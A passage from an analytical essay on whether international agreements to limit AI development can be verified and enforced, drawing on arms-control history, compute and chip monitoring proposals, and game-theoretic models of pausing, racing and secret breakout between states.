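The numbers from the earlier nuclear example illustrate this. B's chance of winning a war is 0.2 now and would be 0.4 with the weapon, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.03 of the stake per period, and a secret programme has a 10% chance of success each year. If the programme costs almost nothing, B complies when A has at least a 26% chance of catching it each year. The required chance rises to about 33% if inspections weaken B, because a weaker B gains more from the weapon. A complies as long as inspections have added no more than 0.04 of the stake per period to what it could get from a war. The levels of access in the table are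 invented.

| What A may inspect | Yearly chance of catching B | What A gains in a war | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it relies on spies and satellites | 15% | 0 | B cheats |
| Declared sites | 35% | 0.02 | Both comply |
| Any site at any time | 90% | 0.08 | A attacks or arms |

If visits to declared sites gave A 0.05 instead of 0.02, none of the three levels would work, and the two states would have no deal even though both wanted one.

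One surprising result is that some deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether B was complying, however tempting the weapon and however slow A's response. If B cheated, A would be no worse off than with no deal, because it would see the cheating and could respond as quickly as it would have without one. Inspections would not have to be perfect. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm, as two AI powers can.

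### The evidence for the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq, where inspections threatened the secrecy that protected Saddam, and on two longer rivalries. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but never agreed to limit aircraft or armies. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked a limit. Inspection was feasible, since the Allies had done it in defeated Germany. But Britain refused it at home because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It feared that if France saw what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it.

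In the 1980s negotiations over intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself because Soviet inspectors might see its stealth technology. In the second round it proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union agreed, and the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. Fujimoto and Benz describe a similar check under the same treaty. The banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons that their warheads gave off.

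Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure shows that the cases are important, but it doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Governments can also use security as an excuse. By Coe and Vaynman's account, Soviet leaders changed their minds partly because they concluded that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence, not military strength. The new leadership under Mikhail Gorbachev may explain the INF Treaty just as well as a new sensor does. Vaynman gives more weight to politics in a later book. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), she argues there that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

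Coe and Vaynman also claim that inspectors could in principle have satisfied Washington that Iraq had disarmed, since the Iraq Survey Group did so at modest cost. But the group worked in a country that American troops had already occupied. Governments, especially those of nuclear powers, are unlikely to grant similar access voluntarily.

### Two properties that make a technology hard to limit

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 military technologies, nearly all of which also have civilian uses, and found that two properties matter most. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how many different uses the technology has in the armed forces and the economy, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors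 would come across.

| | Few uses | Uses throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals that rely on spying or restrict inspectors' movements |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections that states can tolerate | Cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology: almost no deals |

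Nuclear inspections are intrusive because a plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also enrich uranium for bombs. States accept them because an inspector in an enrichment plant learns little about tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner of the table the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons entered it in the 1970s, once the same spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it. In talks from 1978, the Soviet Union repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The United States refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless.

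A technology that is hard to monitor can also become easier to monitor. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos and the space rockets on large open pads, and limits on missiles became possible. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for this, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the change in the rockets. Both probably helped, but the second explanation is more encouraging for AI because governments can influence how developers build and house their systems.

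Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. The same model can plan deliveries or air strikes, and an outsider would need to see inside the system to tell which it was doing. AI is also spreading through so many civilian and military activities that such an inspection could expose almost anything. They recommend regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but admit that others can then respond only after the damage is done. Regulating use is a poor substitute for limiting possession if that damage might be a decisive military defeat.

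A chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to human-level AI. It argues that an international inspectorate modelled on the IAEA would fail because checking a general-purpose model would probably mean disclosing its algorithms and training data. It suggests that leading states and companies form a cartel and require military AI to carry distinguishing marks, such as a technical watermark or separate hardware. Such marks might help to enforce rules on weapons, but they would not show a rival how capable an unmarked civilian model is, or what its owner could do with it in a war.

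The placement of AI is also an extrapolation. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors, and technologies that merely improve other weapons, out of their data because states gain little from limiting them. Counting the absence of treaties on these technologies would have inflated the apparent support for the theory. But AI is largely a technology of this kind, so their 24 cases are better evidence about drones than about chips or training runs.

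### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would be much easier to distinguish. It would need the largest data centres, filled with recognisable AI chips, and the economy could not depend on a system that did not yet exist. A state could protect most of its secrets by keeping the computers that train such systems away from those that run military AI. They add that states would tolerate some leakage of secrets because the danger of racing is so great.

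Some kinds of AI may be easier to limit than others, because what negotiators choose to restrict makes a large difference. Coe and Vaynman show this with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can watch a few big plants that produce bomb material much more easily than all the military bases where someone might assemble a bomb.

But the largest data centres belong to companies that use them to build and run commercial products. A training run meant to produce a better office assistant may look just like one meant to produce superintelligence, and the developer may not know in advance which it will get. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that their claim would also weaken if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

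Their argument works best if the agreement bans large training runs whatever their purpose, because inspectors then don't have to judge intentions. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers between the wars could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but at enormous cost to their economies. A low ceiling on training would similarly make compliance easier to check, but it would mean giving up future commercial systems, which are much of what a leading AI state would hope to keep in a settlement.

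### The treaty without inspectors

The one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, shows what can happen when states sign a limit they cannot check. It bans developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons but allows work with them for peaceful and protective purposes. It created no inspectorate, and a state that suspected another of breaking the ban could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

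The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, helped to administer it, and then greatly expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines, alongside its existing military laboratories. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime production cycle, according to its former director, Ken Alibek, in *Biohazard* (1999).

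In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and several Western scientists found this plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, could investigate on site only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), he and his colleagues showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day.

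In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and revealed to Western governments how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was. American and British experts visited several sites in 1991, but their hosts still denied that the programme existed. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

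A very large violation stayed mostly hidden for about fifteen years, even after an accident that killed dozens of people. American suspicions achieved little because Washington could not prove its case and had no agreed way to demand a visit. Negotiators later spent years drafting an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected it in 2001 for reasons on both sides of the trade-off, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger American biodefence and trade secrets.

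The convention survived, and the United States did not resume making biological weapons. But it had already decided that it had little use for them and could rely on its nuclear forces. A government that believed its rival was secretly building a decisive AI system would have much more reason to break the agreement too.

Compute differs from biology in ways that help inspectors. The fermenters that make vaccines can also grow anthrax, many countries can build them, and a few grams of germs can become a large stock within weeks. Large-scale AI training needs thousands of chips that only a few factories can make, and it uses a lot of electricity for weeks or months. Model weights are more like germs, because one stolen copy can be used to make any number of others. Inspectors are therefore more likely to catch a state that trains a powerful model than one that copies it.

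### Counting and inspecting the hardware

Compliance checks would naturally start with supply records. A registry that tracked every new AI chip from the factory to a data centre would show how many each country had and where they were supposed to be. It would miss chips sold before the registry began, smuggled chips, and the output of any factory that kept false books. Chipmakers and cloud companies already have most of the sales records, but no international body collects them. The United States and China would also need reliable figures from each other's chip suppliers.

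Satellites and power data can reveal large undeclared sites. An H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. That requires substations and cooling equipment that are hard to hide. Since 2025 the research group Epoch AI has estimated the size of large data centres from public satellite images and building permits, partly by counting their cooling units. But 10,000 chips use only 14 megawatts, no more than many factories, and 16 chips use less than some electric car chargers. Satellite images also can't show whether a data centre trains models or streams films.

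Inspectors on site can count the chips, identify their type and see how cables connect them. Training a large model requires very fast links between thousands of chips, so a ban on such links would slow a secret training run, and rewiring the building to evade the ban would leave visible evidence. Physical inspection needs no new technology, but it doesn't show what the chips were used for before the visit, and inspectors might plant a device or learn enough to steal a model. Routes that avoid sensitive rooms and instruments that both sides have examined would reduce these risks, much as limited access did under the INF Treaty.

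### Checking what the chips compute

To find out what the chips have been doing, inspectors would have to check the work itself. In one proposed method, the developer declares each training run and regularly saves the state of the model. It also gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each saved file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. Inspectors later choose segments of the run at random and repeat them on a computer that both sides trust. If the results match, the developer probably did what it declared. If a developer had falsified 5% of the segments, repeating 60 randomly chosen segments would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one false one.

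This method can show how much computing a declared run used and whether it followed the permitted recipe. But it can miss an undeclared run, so inspectors also have to account for the rest of each chip's time. Repeating a run exactly is difficult too, because large clusters round numbers slightly differently each time. The trusted computer would hold the developer's model and data, which would make it an attractive target for spies.

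Researchers have demonstrated parts of this kind of verification on a small scale, but no governments use it to check each other. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues are fairly optimistic that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods, some based on chips or attached devices and others on people. They warn that many of the technologies still have to be built and tested against determined attackers.

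A more basic problem, Fujimoto and Benz argue, is that experts have no agreed way to examine an AI model and show that it will not cause harm, whereas nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. This is a strong objection to a treaty that bans dangerous models. A limit on computing avoids it, because inspectors can count arithmetic operations without anyone agreeing on what makes a model dangerous, but the amount of computing is only a rough measure of the danger governments fear.

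### Building the inspector into the chip

The most ambitious idea is to build the monitoring into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose putting a small security processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that disables the device if someone opens it. The processor could certify what the chip had done or block work that broke the rules. In theory, it could confirm that a training run stayed under the limit without revealing anything else, which would almost remove the trade-off between transparency and security.

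Both sides would first have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie expect existing commercial security features to fall short, since chipmakers design them in a hurry and for lower stakes. They also mention old suspicions that America's National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a back door, which Nvidia denied.

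Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival countries could design the processor together and justify every choice to each other. If the countries could not cooperate that closely, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors' outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie expect the extra cost of duplication to be bearable, for instance if security rose from 5% to 10% of the device's cost.

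Inspectors would also have to watch the factories, because a sound design is useless if someone alters it during production. Aarne and Petrie would take apart about one finished device in a thousand. If a manufacturer had tampered with n devices, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance of detection is less than 10% for 100 altered devices, 63% for 1,000, and over 99% for 5,000. The method is therefore much better at stopping a large secret training run than at protecting a model's weights, since a thief might need only one compromised device to extract them.

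None of this would cover chips made without the processor, and no chips have it yet. Governments would have to register the old chips and monitor them in other ways until they wore out. Aarne and Petrie think countries could introduce a basic version fairly quickly and reach high assurance with enough time, but it is still a proposal. Because the processor can refuse work, a country that found a way to control its rival's processors could switch off the rival's AI in a crisis, so the rival might reasonably prefer human inspectors.

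### Spies and whistleblowers

Intelligence agencies and insiders can find what the other methods miss, including secret sites, forbidden research and plans to break the agreement. Both already exist without a treaty, though an agreement could protect and reward people who report violations. Their evidence arrives irregularly, and a government may be unable to publish it without exposing the source. Accusations based on secret evidence are easy to deny, as the United States found when it accused the Soviet Union over the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

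The Soviet biological weapons program suggests that even a big secret project may be unlikely to leak. If about 30,000 people worked on the program for fifteen years, and one senior insider reached the West in that time, the rate was roughly one in 450,000 per person each year. At that rate, a project with 500 staff would have about a 0.1% chance of exposure in a year. The chance would be 39% if each of the 500 had a 0.1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, but that assumption may be far too optimistic.

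AI engineers in the United States are much freer to talk than Soviet biologists were, and they often change employers. Engineers on a secret Chinese military project would probably be more like the Soviet biologists. Washington would then have more reason than Beijing to fear undetected cheating, and might demand more inspectors than Beijing would want to let in. Coe and Vaynman found the same pattern in the Cold War, when the open United States wanted inspections and the closed Soviet Union resisted them.

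### What remains hardest to see

Research on algorithms is the least visible activity, since a researcher can develop an idea on a few chips and leave with it memorized. Even the interviews and checks in MIRI's plan could not prove that nobody had made a discovery.

Small training runs spread over many sites are also hard to find. In 2024, Prime Intellect led the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion weights, on computers across three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, the run took about 6 × 10²² operations. That is above the level at which MIRI's proposed treaty would require approval, but only a seventeenth of the level it would ban. Frontier models use thousands of times more. Scattered training is still a minor problem for an agreement that limits only the largest runs, but it is already a serious one for a treaty that also covers small runs.

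Copied weights leave even less evidence, because the owner still has the original and the thief doesn't need a suspicious training run.

Finally, a state can get more out of a model it already has by running it for longer. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on one attempt in five, each attempt is independent, and a program can check the answers. Ten attempts then have an 89% chance of producing a solution. A limit on training would not prevent this gain. Inspectors might see only that the chips were busy, as they would also be if the model were serving customers. To rule out a large secret effort, inspectors would have to learn what a country's ordinary AI services were being used for. That would expose business and military secrets, the risk that makes inspection so hard to accept.

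## The payoffs of racing, restraint and secret breakout

An AI agreement has to hold even though inspectors will miss some violations. Whether it can hold depends on what a state would gain by cheating and on what its rival does in the meantime.

### Four outcomes

An agreement to pause AI development can turn out in four ways for a state: both it and its rival pause, it breaks out while its rival waits, both race, or it waits while its rival advances. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives each outcome an illustrative value. Survival is worth 1, and full strategic control is worth a further 4.

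| Outcome for one state | Risk of catastrophe | Share of control | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | Half | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the other does not respond | 20% | All | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | Half | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 20% | None | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by what the state would have if it survived, minus the cost. When both states pause, for example, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

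Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the other state pauses, breaking out is worth 3.2 and pausing only 2.5. If the other state races, racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. Each state therefore races no matter what it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1.0 when they could have had 2.5 by pausing. A promise to pause achieves nothing on its own, so the agreement has to change these values, for instance by making it likely enough that a cheat gets caught.

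### Danger as a reason for restraint

Katzke and Futerman doubt that a race to superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma. People who want the United States to race usually assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption and argue that it makes racing a terrible idea. Racing for that advantage would invite a preventive attack. A system able to defeat any army would be disastrous if its developers lost control of it, and a race would leave them little time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use the system to overpower their own country's democracy.

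Victory is then worth much less than mutual restraint. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Their printed table seems to swap the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the order clear. A state does best to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, and to race if it expects the other to race. They call this a trust dilemma.

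With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that the other will do the same. This is why they think inspections could be good enough even if they are far from perfect. But the threshold is this low because they value mutual restraint at 10, five times as much as racing alone.

With Gan's values, if the risk of catastrophe from a single racer rises from 20% to 35%, breaking out is worth 2.45, slightly less than pausing together, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. But waiting while the other side advances is now worth only 0.45, so a state would have to be about 92% sure of the other's restraint before pausing. Two governments without that confidence could keep racing even though the shared danger has removed the temptation to cheat.

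Fear of what the rival will do can also outweigh fear of the technology. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. Because it considers these outcomes equally bad, the government will build superintelligence. To change its mind, an agreement would have to bring the chance of China building one below 10%. Inspectors might achieve that without convincing anyone that the technology is more dangerous than they thought.

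The argument also depends on both governments seeing the danger. A government that puts the risk at 5% is still in a prisoner's dilemma, and its rival may not know that.

### The advantage of cheating first

Aarne and Petrie approach the problem through the odds of winning. They give an agreement that both sides keep a value of 1, and losing the race a value of 0. Let W be the value of winning, r the risk that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the first state to cheat goes on to win. Neither side gains by cheating if

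W × (1 − r) × q < 1.

With W at 1.5 and r at 10%, q must stay below 0.74 to deter cheating, so a state would need roughly three-to-one odds of winning before it cheated. If W is 2, the limit falls to 0.56, slightly better than even odds. With W still at 2, raising r to 33% would return the limit to about 0.75. Aarne and Petrie base their 10% partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They reason that the risk would be higher if states did not coordinate.

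They also value defeat by a rival no higher than extinction, which they admit is unrealistic. Raising the value of defeat from 0 to 0.3 lowers the first limit from 0.74 to about 0.68, because a failed gamble is then less bad.

Negotiators can't do much about W or r, but the design of the agreement affects q. Aarne and Petrie conclude that the most stable agreement is the one that least improves the first cheater's chance of winning, which may not be the strictest one. If inspectors only watch, a state that discovers cheating can put its own chips back to work at once, so q stays near one half. If the chips themselves enforce the rules, a state that secretly learns to unlock its own can race while its rival's remain locked. They therefore expect agreements based on inspection alone to be more stable in most cases. The exception would be a violation that could be decisive within hours, which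 they find implausible for now.

Removing capability looks worse by this standard, because a state that has dismantled its data centres cannot respond to a breakout until it has rebuilt them, which gives a hidden project that much more time. Leaving the machines in place also has a drawback, since both sides could race at full speed the day after an agreement collapsed.

A state that is ahead may refuse to sign. With W at 1.5 and r at 10%, a leader with an 80% chance of winning expects 1.08 from racing, slightly more than the 1 it would get from the agreement. The state that is behind would have to offer the leader better than equal terms.

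### How much detection deters a breakout

Gan calculates how good monitoring has to be in the prisoner's dilemma above. A leader and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. If one cheats and its rival finds out within the response window, the rival resumes its programme and the cheater gets 1.0, the value of racing. If the rival doesn't find out in time, the cheater gets 3.2.

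Write x for the chance of timely detection. Cheating does not pay if

1.0 × x + 3.2 × (1 − x) ≤ 2.5,

which requires x to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Gan's follower would need 12 months to overtake a leader that had stopped, so the response window starts at 12 months. Monitoring that took 31 months on average to uncover a secret programme would be good enough.

This bar is low because deterrence here means only that cheating is a bad bet. A government that cheats anyway still succeeds at breakout 68% of the time, which may not reassure a rival that thinks its survival is at stake.

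Better monitoring would help, but neither country will spend more than 1.5 on it, because that is how much more pausing together is worth to each than racing. Spending that much at the cost Gan assumes gives at most a 49% chance of timely detection at the start of the pause. A 90% chance would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

There is therefore little room to misjudge the rival. If the rival privately values a successful breakout at 4 instead of 3.2, all else equal, deterring a breakout requires a 50% chance of detection, which is slightly more than either country would find worthwhile.

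### Why the response window shrinks

A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up because most of its progress comes from the leader's ideas. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy and must close the rest of the gap with its own slower research.

The leader could therefore pause alone for up to a year without losing its lead. In the scenario behind Gan's numbers, such a pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and persuading the follower to pause too lowers it only to 27%. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause. After a joint pause of 24 months, the risk is 7%, assuming that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the risk after the same pause is 79%.

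A longer pause runs into a problem that Gan calls the agreement's clock. Compute keeps growing while development is paused, presumably because companies go on serving customers. In the main example, it doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts in the second year therefore has far more chips than one that starts in the first, and it overtakes the leader sooner, even though the visible gap between the two countries' AI has not changed.

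| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Value left to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

As the window shortens, inspectors have to find cheating faster, which costs more. Racing is worth 1.0, so both countries abandon the agreement once restraint is worth less than that after inspection costs. This happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the window falls below 6.89 months. Plan A's pause would last five years.

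In this model, breakout gets faster over time only because compute grows. If the agreement also stopped both sides from adding chips, a breakout in the third year would take as long as one in the first. Gan treats the growth as given, but capping it seems an obvious remedy. The AI industry would have to give up a good deal of expansion, though this would be a much smaller sacrifice than surrendering the chips it already has.

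### What moves the date

Gan varies one assumption at a time.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Resuming development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 60% of the control in a race | 2.9 |
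| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

The model applies only up to 31.8 months. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could overtake it.

If the leader would probably win a race, the follower gains less from pausing on equal terms and has more reason to gamble on a breakout. An agreement whose terms both sides consider fair can therefore still tempt the weaker side to break it.

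Matched safety research requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. This makes the pause safer without making a breakout more rewarding. Gan lowers the risk in a mutual pause from 10% to 6.8%, which raises its value from 2.5 to about 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and both countries can afford more monitoring, so the pause lasts more than six months longer. The extra time disappears if checking the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

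### Rivals of similar strength

Washington and Beijing may have less time than the main example allows. Gan's follower relies so heavily on the leader's ideas that its own research runs only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would permit. China probably has much more compute than that, though nobody has a reliable count. If the follower's own research ran as fast as 7% of the leader's compute would permit, the pause could last 8 months, and at 18% it could last 2.5 months.

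A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and neither country would pay for that. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could begin, but it would last only about five months according to the formula in Gan's appendix.

When the two countries' AI is equally capable, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead immediately. Whether a pause can start, and how long it can last, then depends on how big a lead must be to be decisive. If a six-month lead is enough, no agreement can start. If it takes a 12-month lead, the pause can last 12.4 months, and if it takes an 18-month lead, nearly 23 months. People who expect advanced AI to change military power slowly should therefore be more optimistic about an agreement between equals.

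In the main example, a follower that cheated from the first day while the leader waited out all 36 months would overtake the leader's frozen systems. But the leader would still be the first to build AI better than the top human experts, about three and a half months after restarting. Gan counts being overtaken as a defeat, which makes sense only if the follower could exploit its temporary lead. If all that matters is who builds such AI first, this follower has little reason to cheat.

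### When nobody would dare to resume the race

Deterrence also requires that a government carry out its threat to resume racing if it catches its rival breaking out. In the main example, its payoff is 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting, so the threat is believable. That can change if a race between two countries is far more dangerous than one country advancing alone. If the risk from a lone racer stays at 20%, resuming the race is no longer worthwhile once the risk with two racers passes about 53%. A rival that understands this could break out openly, and better inspections would not deter it.

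This happens when Gan puts the scenario's risks into the game, with an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race and 2.3% in a 36-month pause. At first the leader would rather wait than respond. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race survivable enough that the leader's threat to respond becomes believable. The agreement can then sustain itself until month 10.4, but something else would have to sustain it for the first half-year.

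In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the first day, but pausing is worth so little more than racing that the two countries would stop paying for inspections almost immediately.

Katzke and Futerman treat danger as a reason to cooperate, whereas here it undermines the threat that enforces cooperation. Which view is right depends on where the danger comes from. If one country racing alone is nearly as dangerous as two, a breakout endangers the cheat too, and few governments would try it. If most of the danger comes from two countries racing each other, the cheat can expect its victim to give way, as in the game of chicken. The victim would then need a response less dangerous than racing, such as sanctions.

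### How far to trust the numbers

Gan takes the path of AI progress from a scenario and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so the months in the tables are not forecasts. The game also covers only one review of the agreement at a time. Governments that expected to deal with each other for decades might cooperate more easily, because they would lose later agreements by cheating now. On the other hand, every discovery in the model is true and public, while real inspectors raise false alarms and real intelligence often has to stay secret.

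This model counts only the money spent on monitoring. It leaves out the harm from secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. If that harm to each country were as large as the cost of the inspections, it would have the same effect as doubling the price of monitoring, and the agreement could not start.

When every condition holds, an agreement can survive, but racing also remains a stable outcome. If two governments sign and each then expects the other to cheat, both will cheat.

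The paper is also so new that other researchers have had almost no time to test it. Its single author used an AI system to derive and check the algebra, then checked the output. The direction of the results deserves more confidence than the dates. In every variant with a response window, the window shrinks as compute grows, and doubling the length of the AI takeoff moves the end of the agreement only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

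### What rivals learn about each other

Declarations and site visits would also show each country how strong the other is. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model how such knowledge affects a race for a dangerous military technology. Each state must trade safety against speed, and a disaster would harm all of them. They find that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the odds of winning.

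Information about a rival's capabilities can raise or lower the risk, because states compete less when they learn they are far apart but have more reason to cut corners on safety when they learn they are close. This is an argument against Washington and Beijing swapping detailed figures on chips and models long before they agree on any limits. If the figures showed a close race and the talks then failed, both might take more risks than if they had never seen the figures.

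*The IAEA Solution*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines a deal in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear technology to states that forgo the bomb. If the prize for winning is large, this deal can prevent a race only when the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large.

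Paying the laggard money would work less well than sharing knowledge with it, because the leader could stop paying once the laggard had fallen too far behind to race. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word.

### How an agreement should end

Most proposals to limit AI development are meant to be temporary, but past treaties offer little guidance on how to decide when to end the limits. Finke surveyed the exit clauses of agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the ozone layer and the climate. None of these clauses sets conditions for lifting the limits. They mainly cover how a dissatisfied member can leave. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice, the Paris climate agreement requires one year, and the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms required six months.

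Finke recommends a fixed term of five years for an AI agreement. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits, such as progress against misuse and loss of control. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke models this on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which mostly committed its members to research, and the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits two years later. But Finke would impose limits on AI from the start, because AI advances much faster than ozone depletion.

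A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the final months preparing to race as soon as the agreement ends. Five years is also more than three times as long as the pause can hold in Gan's main example. The comparison is loose, because Finke means a ceiling on training compute, not a complete halt. Still, a five-year agreement would probably need cheaper monitoring or a cap on new chips.

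A short term also gives the follower less reason to cheat. A follower that needs 12 months to overtake the leader gains little by cheating on a 12-month pause, because the leader will restart before the follower can catch up. By Gan's figures, this would hold even without inspectors, provided a breakout by the leader also takes a year to become decisive. The two countries could then renew, but the window would have shrunk to 8.6 months, so the next term would have to be shorter. Each renewal would also require some confidence that neither country had already started cheating.

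Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, to apply only in extraordinary events. That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

Between the two leading rivals, notice of withdrawal mostly removes surprise. If a country gives notice and observes the limits until the notice expires, its rival can prepare to restart on the same day. The departing country can then expect the open-race payoff of 1.0, not the 3.2 from a successful breakout. Requiring notice does not stop a country from cheating in secret.

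The effect of a notice period on the response window depends on whether the inspectors stay. If a country could expel them on the day it gave notice, while its rival had to observe the limits for another four months, the rival would lose most of its time to respond, which is 5.74 months at month 24 of Gan's pause. If the inspectors stayed until the end of the notice period, and the rival could respond to any violation immediately, the four months would give the rival extra warning.

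North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice just before it took effect. When it left in 2003, it claimed that only one day of the old notice period remained. The wording of an AI agreement could prevent this by requiring a state that suspends its notice to serve the full period if it later decides to leave.

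## Enforcement by threatened sabotage

A government that catches its rival breaking out of an agreement can resume its own programme, but this may not help if it is too far behind. It could instead disable the rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, bases a strategy on threatening to do so. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. No other proposal relies so heavily on changing a rival's odds and costs. Both countries keep their chips, models and engineers, and need not sign anything at first.

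### The reasoning behind MAIM

If the United States alone built superintelligence, it might gain a decisive advantage, and no earlier promise could then bind it. China and Russia would therefore want to stop the project before it was finished. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that even American allies would be alarmed, because the developers might lose control of the system.

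These rivals could threaten measures from covert interference to open attack, starting with the mildest and escalating if the project continued. A government that expects these measures to work should expect its bid for dominance to fail, so it has little reason to try.

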